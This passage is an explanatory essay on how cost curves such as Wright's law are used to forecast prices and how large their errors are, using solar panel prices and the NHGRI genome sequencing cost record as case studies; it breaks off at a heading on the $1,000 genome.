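# What failed cost forecasts teach about forecasting AI prices and capabilities

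## How cost curves are drawn and extended into forecasts

A cost curve shows how a technology's cost or price changes over time, or as its makers produce more of it. Forecasters extend the curve past its last point to estimate future costs. Energy planners use these forecasts to choose which technologies to support, and investors use them to guess when a new product will undercut an old one. Some forecasts came true, as with solar panels, but cultured meat and fusion power have not reached the prices their backers once expected. Analysts now draw similar curves for the price of running AI models, the cost of training them and the length of the tasks they can complete.

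The practice goes back to 1936, when Theodore Wright observed that the labour and materials needed to build an aeroplane fell steadily as total output grew. The Boston Consulting Group later extended the idea to all the costs of getting a product to its user, according to *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021).

### Two rules for extending the curve

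Wright's law, or the experience curve, is the rule that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (total output to date) doubles. As a formula:

C = C₀ · x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, C is the cost of a unit at that point, C₀ is the cost of the first unit, and b sets the steepness. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), however large x already is. The percentage by which the cost falls with each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate. McDonald and Schrattenholzer (2002), in *Learning curves and technology assessment*, use it as a single indicator of progress in energy technologies, counting doublings of installed capacity. Some authors instead quote 2^(−b), the "progress ratio"; a ratio of 0.8 is a learning rate of 20%.

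Modest differences in the learning rate compound. Take a product that costs $100 today:

| Learning rate | After 1 doubling | After 5 doublings | After 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $85 | $44 | $20 |
| 20% | $80 | $33 | $11 |
| 25% | $75 | $24 | $6 |

Ten doublings means a thousandfold rise in cumulative production, which is possible for a new product but not for an old commodity. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, ran projections at these same three rates for electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen. They chose a range because learning rates for new technologies are scarce and very uncertain. Estimates vary widely even for older technologies. Gambhir and colleagues reproduce a survey in which a dozen studies of onshore wind gave learning rates from −11% (costs rose) to 32%. Over ten doublings, a cost of $100 would rise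 to $284 at the lowest rate and fall to $2 at the highest.

The rival rule ignores production and looks only at the calendar. It is the time trend, or generalised Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

C = C₀ · e^(μt)

where t is time in years, C₀ is now the cost at the start, and μ is the yearly rate of change, negative when cost falls.

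The two rules give the same forecast whenever cumulative production grows at a steady percentage. If cumulative production follows x = x₀ · e^(rt), Wright's law gives a cost proportional to e^(−brt), which is a time trend with μ = −br. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

For example, a 20% learning rate means b = 0.322, and growth of 30% a year means r = 0.262. Their product is 0.084, so cost falls by about 8% a year. Counting in doublings gives the same answer, since 30% growth is 0.38 of a doubling and 0.8^0.38 is 0.92. At 30% growth, ten doublings take about 26 years.

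If growth in cumulative production then slows to 10% a year, Wright's law with the same 20% learning rate gives a fall in cost of only 3% a year, while the time trend still gives 8%. After ten years, the $100 product costs $74 under Wright's law and $43 under the time trend. This difference will matter for solar and wind. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate that at present growth rates solar and wind would be the only sources of useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. They consider it an open question which rule will forecast costs better after that.

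### How large the errors usually are

A cost curve drawn as a single line doesn't show how wrong its forecast might be. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) set out to estimate that error, and their method is the closest thing the field has to a calibrated measure of it.

They work with the logarithm of cost, y, so that a constant percentage fall becomes a straight line. Each year y changes by a steady amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

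y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. In this model shocks are permanent, so if a materials shortage pushes the cost up one year, the next year's change starts from the higher level. The more common method fits a line through all the points and treats each departure from it as temporary. With a random walk, the forecaster instead starts from the latest observed cost and adds the average past yearly change for each year ahead. That average depends only on the first and last points of the record.

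Two things can then go wrong. New shocks arrive and pile up, and the forecaster may have misjudged the drift, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast. For a forecast τ years ahead, from a record of m yearly changes with shocks of typical size K, the expected squared error is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the new shocks. No amount of past data removes it. The τ²/m term comes from the misjudged drift, and it shrinks as the record lengthens. (Farmer and Lafond add a correction for having to estimate K as well, which is large only for very short records.)

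If K is 0.1, a typical shock moves cost by about 10%. A ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes then typically misses by a factor of 1.7 in either direction, and one based on sixteen changes misses by a factor of 1.5. For twenty-year forecasts, the factors are 2.7 and 2.0.

To test whether real technologies behave like this, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 of them, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount and dropped the other thirteen, which included nuclear electricity and crude oil. Their error bands therefore describe technologies whose costs were already falling. In Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors*, the economist William Nordhaus makes the related point that such laws can work only for technologies that survive.

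Then they ran hindcasts, which are forecasts made only from past data and compared with what happened next. For each technology, they started from every possible past year and used the six years of costs up to that point to forecast each later year, up to twenty years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's own K, which let them pool errors from products as different as milk and memory chips.

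The errors grew with the length of the forecast almost exactly as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice the expected size. Farmer and Lafond put this down to autocorrelation, the tendency of shocks in neighbouring years to go in the same direction, so that one unusually good year often follows another. Such shocks cancel less, so the total drifts further. They modelled each year's shock as a fresh shock plus a fraction θ of the previous year's fresh shock. With θ at 0.63, the theory matched the errors at nearly every horizon. In the ten-year example above, this change raises the typical miss from 1.7 to 2.0 for the short record and from 1.5 to 1.7 for the longer one.

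They chose 0.63 because it made the error sizes match, while the average across individual technologies was only about 0.25, so the match in overall size is partly a result of fitting. The way the errors grew over twenty years is better evidence, since a single adjustable number could easily have failed to reproduce it.

In the same hindcasts, longer records gave smaller errors, up to the sixteen yearly changes that most of the tests allowed, which suggests that old data remain useful. Forecasts more than about eleven years ahead showed signs of being slightly too optimistic, though few of the records were long enough to test this well. Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. Costs of DRAM, a type of computer memory, fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.45 a year with shocks of 0.38, while for milk both figures were 0.02. Fast progress is therefore harder to forecast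 in absolute terms, even when the trend is clear.

Those error bands are wide compared with the predicted change in cost. A technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year usually has shocks of about 10% too. Over a decade, the trend lowers its cost by a factor of about 2.7, and the forecast typically misses by a factor of between 1.7 and 2. Farmer and Lafond applied the model to solar modules, where a record of 33 yearly changes kept the bands narrower. Many newer technologies have far shorter records.

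### Wright's law against the time trend

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six forecasting rules on past data from 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with the time trend close behind. A more elaborate rule that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast badly, so they discarded it. Perhaps their most useful finding is that errors differed about ten times more between technologies than between rules, so knowing what sort of technology is being forecast matters far more than choosing the right formula.

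*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with the random-walk method. When one rule missed badly, the other nearly always missed in the same direction by a similar amount. Wright's law was only slightly better, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. An earlier study by Alberth had found Wright's law far better, but the larger pooled tests do not support that.

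The comparison also favored Wright's law because Lafond and colleagues used the cumulative production that actually occurred in the forecast years, which no forecaster has in advance. In practice, a forecaster must first predict production, and any error in that prediction carries over into the cost forecast. They conclude that for a forecast that assumes business as usual, the time trend is simpler and almost as accurate.

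The tie follows from Sahal's algebra and the smoothness of running totals. Production in most of these industries grew roughly exponentially. Yearly output varies, but one bad year barely changes a total that includes every earlier year. Lafond and colleagues calculated that if production grows at 10% a year with random swings of 10%, the growth of cumulative production swings by only about 2%. Growth that steady makes cumulative production hard to distinguish from a time trend.

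Their data also show why a learning rate by itself is a poor guide to how fast costs fall. Their estimates imply learning rates of about 83% for milk and 44% for transistors. Yet the transistor's cost fell by nearly 40% a year, while the milk series, which tracks a measure of performance instead of cost, improved by only about 2% a year. Cumulative milk production was growing at less than 1% a year, so it would take about a century to double.

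The choice of rule does matter for policy. A government can lower a product's price by subsidising output if making more of it causes its cost to fall, but not if the cost falls with time regardless. The correlation between output and cost cannot settle which is true, because cheaper products also sell more. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of Second World War production in which stimulating demand did bring prices down, though the time trend had about the same predictive power there too.

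### Cost, price and what counts as a unit

Cost is what the maker spends, and price is what the buyer pays. Many cost curves are really price curves, since firms rarely publish their costs. The difference between price and cost is the seller's margin, which can change even when costs don't. A firm that makes a product for $50 and sells it for $100 can halve the price once by giving up its whole margin. On a price curve with a 20% learning rate, that cut looks like the progress from about three doublings of cumulative production, even though the firm's costs haven't changed. Shortages can raise prices while production costs keep falling. Lafond and colleagues warn that using prices in place of costs introduces bias whenever the two change at different rates, for instance when firms sell cheaply early on to win a market.

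The unit being priced can also change. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is much the same in any decade, but televisions change, and if they get better, a falling price per set understates the progress. A quality-adjusted price corrects for this. Farmer and Lafond wanted to make such corrections throughout but found it would take too much work, so some of the error they measured comes from the units.

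When only some parts of a unit get cheaper, its total cost can fall more slowly over time, as in wind power. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that turbines had become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while the rest of the investment in a wind farm, such as installation and permits, had not become cheaper in almost three decades. Bigger turbines save money on the machine but are harder to put up. Suppose the two parts start at $50 each and follow these trends. The total falls by 2% in the first year, but thirty years later it is $65 and falling by less than 1% a year. Someone who fitted a line to the early years would still predict 2%. The flat part acts as a cost floor, a level below which cost cannot fall without a change of materials, physics or design. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the floor for wind electricity at about $35 per megawatt-hour.

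A cost forecast also depends on what the forecaster counts as one technology. The two main commercial types of electrolyser are made from different materials in different kinds of factory. Atouife and Jenkins point out that if a forecaster puts both on a single curve, building only one type still lowers the projected cost of the other.

### Four things that people call a forecast

A fitted curve, as described so far, extends a record of real transactions or production costs. Its great advantage is that hindcasts can show how far off such curves tend to be. But forecasters need a record to start from, and they have to assume that whatever lowered costs before will keep doing so.

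An analyst can make an engineering cost estimate without past cost data by listing the materials, equipment and labour that a planned plant would require and adding up their costs. This is often the only option for something that nobody has built, and it can show which component is keeping the cost high. Gambhir and colleagues note that the method tends to assume the present design will stay the same and cannot by itself show how the price of each part will change. To estimate those changes, the analyst has to ask experts, whose ranges tend to be too narrow, or borrow a learning rate from elsewhere. The *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) borrows a rate, applying Wright's formula to the parts of a fusion plant that might benefit from repeated manufacture. The resulting cost curve contains no observed costs. Even expert forecasts can be far off, and Farmer and Lafond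 mention that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

An official target is a level that a government or agency wants to reach. Farmer and Lafond's graph of coal, nuclear and solar prices includes a dashed line at five cents per kilowatt-hour, a goal the US Department of Energy once set. Readers can easily mistake such a line for a prediction. Targets steer research money, which may help to meet them, but an agency can set an ambitious target without claiming that it is likely to be met.

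A company making a promise about its costs knows the most about them and has the most to gain from a low number. The public usually hears a single headline figure, which may be a best case or the cost of a prototype. A company can also keep a promise about price by selling at a loss, so a kept promise doesn't prove that the cost came down.

Cost forecasts miss in both directions. Gambhir and colleagues describe how forecasters overestimated the fall in nuclear costs and underestimated the fall in offshore wind costs. In 2011 Policy Exchange, a British think-tank, argued that subsidised offshore wind was being built too fast for anyone to learn how to make it cheaper. Offshore wind has since become one of the cheapest low-carbon sources of electricity. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, finds that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that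 matter most for cutting emissions.

A forecast held if the cost later recorded, in the same unit and after inflation, fell within the forecaster's range. Many forecasters gave no range. For those, the range used here is a factor of two either way after ten years, and less over shorter periods, which is about what Farmer and Lafond's errors imply for a technology of ordinary volatility. A forecast was too slow if the real cost came in below the range or reached the forecast level years early. It stalled if the cost ended above the range, or if the date passed with nobody selling the product. It also stalled if the cost stayed flat or rose when it was supposed to fall, even within a factor of two, because otherwise a forecast of a modest decline could pass without any decline. For a quantity that is meant to rise, such as the length of task an AI can complete, the same tests apply with the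 directions reversed.

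## Solar panel prices

A solar panel, or module, is a set of wired-up silicon cells behind glass, and the industry prices it per watt of power that it produces in full sun. Between 1975 and 2022 the average price fell from $115 a watt to $0.26 after inflation, while total installed capacity grew about two-million-fold. Rosling (2023), in *Solar panel price trend*, reproduces the yearly figures in 2021 dollars:

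| Year | Total installed (megawatts) | Price per watt |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 0.5 | $115 |
| 1980 | 8 | $32 |
| 1990 | 212 | $10.53 |
| 2000 | 1,103 | $5.66 |
| 2004 | 3,050 | $4.11 |
| 2008 | 14,725 | $4.15 |
| 2012 | 101,645 | $0.95 |
| 2022 | 1,046,614 | $0.26 |

The price record in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines one set of prices up to 2003, a second for 2004 to 2009, and European benchmark prices from 2010. It excludes installation costs.

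Prices have kept falling since 2022, though not everywhere. The cheapest type of panel in Europe cost €0.116 ($0.132) a watt, or about $0.11 in 2021 dollars, according to *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). *Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026) listed September prices of $0.11 a watt in China, $0.14 to $0.25 in India and $0.30 in the United States, where the figure reflects import tariffs. The median price of panels imported into the United States had risen by more than 40% since the latest round of tariffs, according to *Price of US solar module imports up more than 40%* (Casey, 2026). By December, *US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules* (2026) put the American price above $0.40 a watt, about three times the European one.

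Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%* gives the usual learning rate, a 20% price drop per doubling of capacity. The rate depends a good deal on the years chosen, and also on the price survey. Calculated from the first and last years of each period, Rosling's series gives 25% for 1975 to 2022, but 21% for 1980 to 2004 and 28% from 2004 on. *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model* (Nemet 2005) compared the two most complete price surveys of the time and got 26% from one and 17% from the other.

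### The American target of $0.50 a watt

After the oil embargo of 1973, the US government decided to make solar power cheap enough for ordinary use. A conference at Cherry Hill, New Jersey, that October proposed a price of $0.50 a watt by 1985, with factories producing 500 megawatts a year. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory took on the job in 1975. The programme's final report, *Electricity from Photovoltaic Solar Cells* (Callaghan and McDonald, 1986), shows how the goal changed. The conference had set the price in 1974 dollars. The laboratory kept the $0.50 figure but restated it in 1975 dollars, which lowered the target by about 9% in real terms because inflation had been nearly 10% that year. In 1976 the deadline moved to 1986.

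In the mid-1980s, panels sold for about $5 a watt, against an original goal of $1.07, both in 1985 dollars. Callaghan and McDonald nonetheless describe the goal as "very nearly met". Their evidence is an engineering cost estimate of $1.45 a watt for a factory that nobody had built, which would combine the best techniques of the day and make 25 megawatts of panels a year. American factories together made about 8 megawatts in 1985.

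In 2021 dollars the goal is between $2.00 and $2.30, depending on the base year. The world price fell below that level in 2010 or 2011, about 25 years late. *The Jet Propulsion Laboratory low-cost solar array project, 1974-1986* lists the programme's other dated goals in 1975 dollars. The price reached the 1982 goal of $2 around 1994. The goal for 1990 was $0.10 to $0.30, and the price reached the top of that range in 2012.

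Underfunding was one reason for the miss. Cherry Hill had recommended $295 million over ten years for this type of panel, and about half of that arrived after adjusting for inflation. Oil worries faded, and in 1981 the government told the laboratory to leave commercialisation to industry. The shortfall in volume also contributed to the miss, but it can't explain all of it. When the world first added roughly 500 megawatts in a single year, in 2003, the price was $4.76 in 2021 dollars, more than double the target.

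The early price curve for solar panels was misleading. Between 1975 and 1979 the price fell by 29% with each doubling of cumulative capacity. A forecaster who extended that rate to the 1,103 megawatts installed by 2000 would have predicted $2.70 a watt, but the actual price was $5.66. Nemet traces much of the early fall to a change in what the industry was selling. In 1974 satellites made up 96% of the market, and their panels cost 2.5 times as much per watt as panels for the ground. By 1979 ground panels had 64% of sales. That shift would have lowered the average price by more than a third even if neither kind of panel had become cheaper.

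Ground panels could use the whole silicon wafer, including the flawed edges, and had to meet much looser reliability standards. Satellite buyers had probably also paid higher margins. A forecaster in 1979 could have found this out by pricing the two kinds of panel separately.

The target was wrong by a factor of about five, even though the price fell roughly ninefold in eleven years. The research also had lasting value. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, reports that almost all of the twenty most important improvements in solar cells came between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, most of them in the United States.

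### What made panels cheaper

Wright's law doesn't explain how more production lowers the price. Nemet tried to find out by estimating how much each change in the panel or the factory had saved. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, later did the same with costs in place of prices. They began with an equation, which in simplified form is:

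cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per panel × yield)

Yield is the share of panels that leave the factory in working order. Plant costs per panel, such as labour, electricity and machinery, are proportional to the factory's size raised to the power −0.27, so a factory ten times as large has plant costs about 46% lower per panel. Kavlak and colleagues then calculated how much of the total change came from each term.

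The two studies agree on what changed and disagree about how much it mattered:

| Source of saving | Nemet, 1980–2001 | Kavlak and colleagues, 1980–2001 | Kavlak and colleagues, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger factories | 43% | 8% | 36% |
| More efficient panels | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper silicon | 12% | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon used | 3% | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 3% | 11% | 16% |
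| Cheaper other materials | not counted | 22% | 14% |
| Better yield | 2% | 7% | 7% |

Most of the disagreement over factory size comes from how each study measured it. Nemet measured output in watts and estimated that the average factory grew from 125 kilowatts to 14 megawatts a year, more than a hundredfold. He applied the savings to the whole cost of the panel. Kavlak and colleagues started from a larger, 1-megawatt factory and counted panels. Each panel had become nearly three times as powerful by 2001, so the number of panels a factory made rose less than fivefold. They also applied the savings only to plant costs. Their approach is more careful, because more efficient panels raise a factory's output in watts, and measuring size in watts can count that efficiency gain twice.

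Neither study attributes much of the fall to learning by doing, the improvement that comes from repeating the same work, which is the usual justification for Wright's law. Nemet found that universities and government laboratories made ten of the 16 advances in cell efficiency after 1980, though they produced almost no panels. Kavlak and colleagues attribute most of the fall to research, with larger factories nearly as important after 2001. Yet in Nemet's data cumulative capacity predicts price with an R² of 0.985. Both can be true if a growing market paid for bigger factories and more private research. In that case, the curve works as a forecast as long as growth keeps funding them.

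### The silicon shortage

From 2004 to 2008, total capacity nearly quintupled, but the price did not fall. At a 20% learning rate, it should have dropped from $4.11 to about $2.50. Yu, van Sark and Alsema (2011), in *Unraveling the photovoltaic technology learning curve by incorporation of input price changes*, pointed out that a simple learning curve would show no technical progress in such a period, and added input prices to the curve to correct for this.

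Purified silicon was the input that mattered. Solar firms had long relied on wafers that computer-chip makers rejected, and chip makers used more than 80% of purified silicon before 2000. The solar industry's demand overtook theirs around 2006. Kavlak and colleagues report that silicon prices surged between 2005 and 2008 and that producers responded by expanding capacity. By 2012 silicon was cheaper than it had been in 2001, and about 90% of it went into solar cells.

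The panel price fell to $2.78 in 2009 and $1.77 in 2011. In 2012 it reached $0.95, below the $1.33 that a 20% learning rate starting from 2004 would have given.

The figures needed to recognize the stall in panel prices as a pause were available in 2007. A panel needed about 18 grams of silicon per watt in 2001, so every extra $50 a kilogram added $0.90 to the price of a watt. By 2008 the real price was about $1.70 above the trend, which a rise of some $90 a kilogram would explain, and spot prices rose by more than that. Silicon is abundant, but refineries were scarce, and high prices gave companies a reason to build more. Meanwhile, panel makers were still improving their product by cutting thinner wafers and wasting less of each ingot, and buyers kept buying.

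The price had risen before, by 7% between 1988 and 1990, and then fallen again. In 2004 the Dutch energy research centre ECN warned that a large increase in market support "temporarily leads to higher module prices" (ECN 2004, contents list).

A random-walk forecast made in 2008 would have started from $4.15 and, falling at the usual 10% a year, reached about $2.80 by 2012, nearly three times the real price. Extending the older trend would have worked much better in this case, although the random walk does better on average across technologies. Farmer and Lafond note that the episode also widened the error bands on their own solar forecast, because it made the price look more volatile.

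### Forecasts of too little growth

Forecasters of solar prices were most wrong about how fast production would grow. Nemet assumed that the industry would grow by 15% a year and used the two learning rates to calculate when panels would reach $0.30 a watt, a middling estimate of what would make them competitive. They would get there in 2039 at the higher learning rate and in 2067 at the lower one. Nemet wanted to show how sensitive the date is to the learning rate, but the growth rate turned out to matter as much.

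Panels reached that price, about $0.44 in 2021 dollars, in 2018. The learning rate from 2001 to 2018 was 26%, equal to the higher of the two rates, but cumulative capacity grew by 41% a year.

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, made the same error for longer. The main scenarios in its annual *World Energy Outlook* assume that governments carry out policies they have already adopted or announced. For more than a decade, those scenarios showed yearly solar installations staying roughly level or growing slowly, and each new edition had to start from a higher level. The agency says, fairly, that its scenarios are not predictions, but many readers planned around them.

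Even a very poor forecast of growth causes only a limited error in a price forecast, because each missed doubling of capacity leaves out just one learning step. Suppose a planner in 2010 had assumed that the world would keep adding 17.5 gigawatts a year, as it did that year. The planner would have forecast 250 gigawatts of capacity in 2022, less than a quarter of the real total. With a 20% learning rate, the price forecast would have been only about 60% too high.

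Energy models did worse. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. The projections were too low partly because modellers set limits by hand, such as a maximum growth rate or a cost floor that the price soon fell below.

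### Two forecasts that extended the curve

Farmer and Lafond started their solar forecast from a 2013 price of $0.82 a watt and assumed that prices would fall about 10% a year, with typical yearly shocks of 15%. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The forecast's central path gives $0.22 a watt for 2026, in 2013 dollars. The European price in October 2026 is less than half that, about $0.10 in the same money. This is still within the forecast's range, though close to the bottom, since one standard deviation either way runs from about $0.09 to $0.53. Part of the gap was there from the start, because the European benchmark for 2013 was nearer $0.63 than $0.82. For American buyers, who now pay more than $0.40 a watt, or $0.29 in 2013 dollars, the central path was too optimistic.

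Way and colleagues applied Wright's law with random shocks to several energy technologies and forecast costs under different rates of deployment, with faster deployment leading to lower costs. Since 2022, panel prices have fallen faster than a 20% learning rate predicts. At that rate, a fall from $0.26 to the $0.11 of late 2026 would take nearly four doublings of cumulative capacity, to about 14 terawatts. The world has nowhere near that much solar, and the International Energy Agency's latest forecast is for 3.6 terawatts of additions by 2031.

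Some of that extra fall may not last. In August 2026 PV Tech, a trade publication, reported that Chinese wafers were selling for less than they cost to make. Chinese firms have built far more capacity than they can use, and in January pv magazine's *China PV module prices expected to hit $0.12/W in H2* (2026) reported that regulators had halted a $7 billion industry plan to reduce that capacity. Selling at a loss means that prices have fallen further than costs, the reverse of what happened in 2008. A forecaster who starts from today's price could mistake those losses for a lasting fall in costs.

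### Panel, system or electricity

People mostly buy solar panels for the electricity, and its cost also depends on the frames, wiring, inverters, land and labour, on how long the panel lasts, and on how sunny the site is. In the American programme's own figures, Callaghan and McDonald estimated that panels at the goal price of $1.07 a watt would have produced electricity at $0.264 per kilowatt-hour. Panels at $1.45 a watt, from the factory that nobody built, would have produced it at $0.275. Those panels would have cost 36% more, but their electricity only 4% more, because they were newer and more efficient and needed less land and framing. Even at the goal price, solar electricity would have cost well above the $0.17 that power companies were expected to need in the 1990s, so the programme could have hit its target and still failed to sell to them.

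The price per watt isn't adjusted for how long a panel lasts, so it understates the progress since the 1980s. In 1975 some ground panels failed within six months. Nemet records that one leading maker offered five-year warranties before the mid-1980s and 25-year warranties by 1999.

*Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (Baumgärtner, 2025) estimates that the cost of solar electricity has fallen about a hundredfold since 1990. Panels became about 41 times cheaper between 1990 and 2022.

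Published learning rates for solar panels and solar electricity can look further apart than they are because they cover different periods. The energy magazine en:former gives a price fall of about a fifth per doubling for panels, over more than four decades, and 36% for electricity, over the 2010s alone. From 2010 to 2019, panel prices fell by 35% per doubling, almost the same as electricity.

The cost of a whole solar plant is likely to fall more slowly than panel prices from here, because the plant's other parts have been getting cheaper more slowly than the panels, as Farmer and Lafond noted. If everything except the panel costs $0.60 a watt and the panel costs $0.13, halving the panel's price lowers the cost of the plant by only 9%.

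## The cost of sequencing a genome

Solar panel prices strayed from their trend for a few years and then returned to it. Genome sequencing has never had a single trend to return to. Sequencing a genome means reading the order of the chemical letters, or bases, in an organism's DNA, and a human genome has about 3 billion of them. The US National Human Genome Research Institute, or NHGRI, a government agency, tracked what this cost at the laboratories it funded. Between 2001 and 2022 its figure fell about 180,000-fold, in very uneven stages:

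| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Pace of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001 – Oct 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 35% a year |
| Oct 2007 – April 2012 | $7.1 million | $5,901 | 79% a year |
| April 2012 – April 2015 | $5,901 | $4,211 | 11% a year |
| April – Oct 2015 | $4,211 | $1,245 | 70% in six months |
| Oct 2015 – May 2022 | $1,245 | $525 | 12% a year |

Most of these figures come from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, a history of the series. Its column of genome costs is misaligned by three rows after 2015, so the later dates here follow its column of costs per million bases. The last figure, $525, comes from Komadina's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*. None of the figures are adjusted for inflation.

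There is no official figure for 2025 or 2026. The copy of the series in Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* still ends in 2022. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain that NHGRI's projects had spread across many research groups, and that companies now sell methods too different for one curve to describe. The remaining figures are sellers' claims. Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, announced a $200 genome in 2022, and Front Line Genomics was still giving that figure in 2024.

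### Why the cost fell in steps

The figures up to October 2007 are for Sanger sequencing, an older method that reads DNA in fragments of 500 to 600 bases. Those from January 2008 onward are for "next-generation" machines, which read vast numbers of much shorter fragments at once. The cost of a genome fell 21-fold in the year after October 2007.

The date of the drop depends partly on when NHGRI added new machines to its cost curve. In 2005, its laboratories began reporting which machines they owned, and the institute often collected data on new models before they entered routine use, but it kept them off the curve until 2008. A forecaster in 2007 could therefore have known that a different method was coming, but not how cheap it would be.

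Muir, Li and colleagues argue in *The real cost of sequencing* (2016) that a long exponential fall in cost is often a series of S-shaped curves. Each method improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its technical limits, and the overall trend continues only if another method takes over in time. Hard drives went through five basic storage technologies this way. In sequencing, the switch to a new method in 2008 was abrupt, and by 2012 most of the easy improvements to the new machines had already been made.

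The drop in 2015 came from Illumina's HiSeq X Ten. Its chemistry was much the same as before, but it packed DNA more densely onto each slide and used many machines in parallel. Muir and colleagues note that newer equipment generally raised the fixed cost of sequencing and lowered the cost of each extra sample, which benefits laboratories that sequence a great deal.

### What a forecaster would have predicted

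The first two rows below give forecasts that continue the average yearly fall in cost from the latest figure in a record. One uses the record up to October 2007, and the other uses the record from January 2008 to October 2012. The next two rows apply Wright's law to the same records, using the laboratories' cumulative output, which Wetterstrand and LoTempio also list. The learning rates are 40% for the earlier record and 45% for the later one.

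| Forecast | Jan 2015 | Oct 2015 | May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time trend, 2001–2007 | $326,000 | $237,000 | $14,400 |
| Time trend, 2008–2012 | $361 | $137 | $0.03 |
| Wright's law, 2001–2007 | $19,800 | $13,600 | $3,420 |
| Wright's law, 2008–2012 | $3,250 | $2,080 | $406 |
| **Recorded cost** | **$3,970** | **$1,245** | **$525** |

The 2007 time trend gave a cost 190 times too high for late 2015. The 2012 trend gave a cost nine times too low for the same date, and a cost of three cents per genome for 2022. Fitting a line through every point barely changes the first forecast and roughly halves the second one's figures for 2015, which were already too low. A single line from the first point of the whole series to the last also fails, since it is about 22 times too high in October 2012.

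Error bands would not have reflected the coming change in sequencing method. Farmer and Lafond's formula estimates future errors from past fluctuations in a technology's cost, and the 2001 to 2007 data came before that change. Yearly shocks in that period were only about 18%, so the formula gives a typical error of a factor of two to three over eight years.

Wright's law beat the time trend by far more than it had in the pooled tests because sequencing output grew unevenly. Output rose 1,200-fold between January 2008 and October 2012, then only 25-fold in the nearly ten years that followed. Wright's law ties cost to output, so it predicted a slower decline in cost after 2012, while the time trend assumed a constant rate. The Wright's law forecast from the 2008–2012 data is within a factor of two of the recorded cost at all three dates.

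The test makes forecasting look easier than it was, though, since it uses actual output, which rose largely because sequencing had become cheap. A forecaster in 2007 would have had to predict a 5,400-fold rise in cumulative output over eight years, and the resulting cost forecast would still have been 11 times too high.

### What NHGRI means by the cost of a genome

NHGRI's figure is an estimate, not the recorded cost of sequencing a particular genome. Laboratories reported what it cost to produce a megabase (a million bases) of raw sequence from any organism, and the institute multiplied this cost by the number of megabases a human genome would need. Human DNA did not make up most of the laboratories' output until 2009.

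That number depends on the method. A laboratory has to read each part of the genome several times over to get a reliable result, and shorter fragments need more readings because they are harder to fit together:

| Method | Fragment length (bases) | Readings of each base | Megabases per genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanger, 2001–2007 | 500–600 | 6 | 18,000 |
| 454, January 2008 only | 300–400 | 10 | 30,000 |
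| Illumina and SOLiD, from April 2008 | 75–150 | 30 | 90,000 |

Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of sequencing a megabase of DNA fell 26-fold, from $397 to $15, but the cost of sequencing a genome fell only fivefold because each genome now required sequencing five times as many megabases. A forecaster who used the cost per megabase to predict the cost per genome would have greatly overstated the savings.

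The finished product also changed. Since 2008 the cost figure has assumed that the laboratory aligns its fragments with an existing reference genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the "$1000 genome is really the $1000 alignment". Assembling a genome without a reference takes more readings, so today's low costs depend on the expensive first genome.

According to NHGRI, the figure includes labour, chemicals, utilities, administration, overheads, the first stage of data processing, and the price of the machines spread over three years. It excludes quality control, development of new methods, computer equipment, management of individual projects, and nearly all analysis, including finding variants and interpreting them. Before 2004, the laboratories reported broader costs that included technology and software development. The estimate halved between October 2003 and April 2004, and the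 narrower definition may explain some of the drop.

Popular accounts often start from a figure that covers more than sequencing a genome. MIT Technology Review's *The $1,000 Genome Is Here* (2014) compares the $1,000 genome with a first genome that cost $2.7 billion. That was the American budget for the whole Human Genome Project, including mapping, work on other species and research on ethics. NHGRI estimates that the first draft sequence cost about $300 million worldwide, and that everything needed to produce the first finished genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

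### The $1,000 genome and the $100 genome

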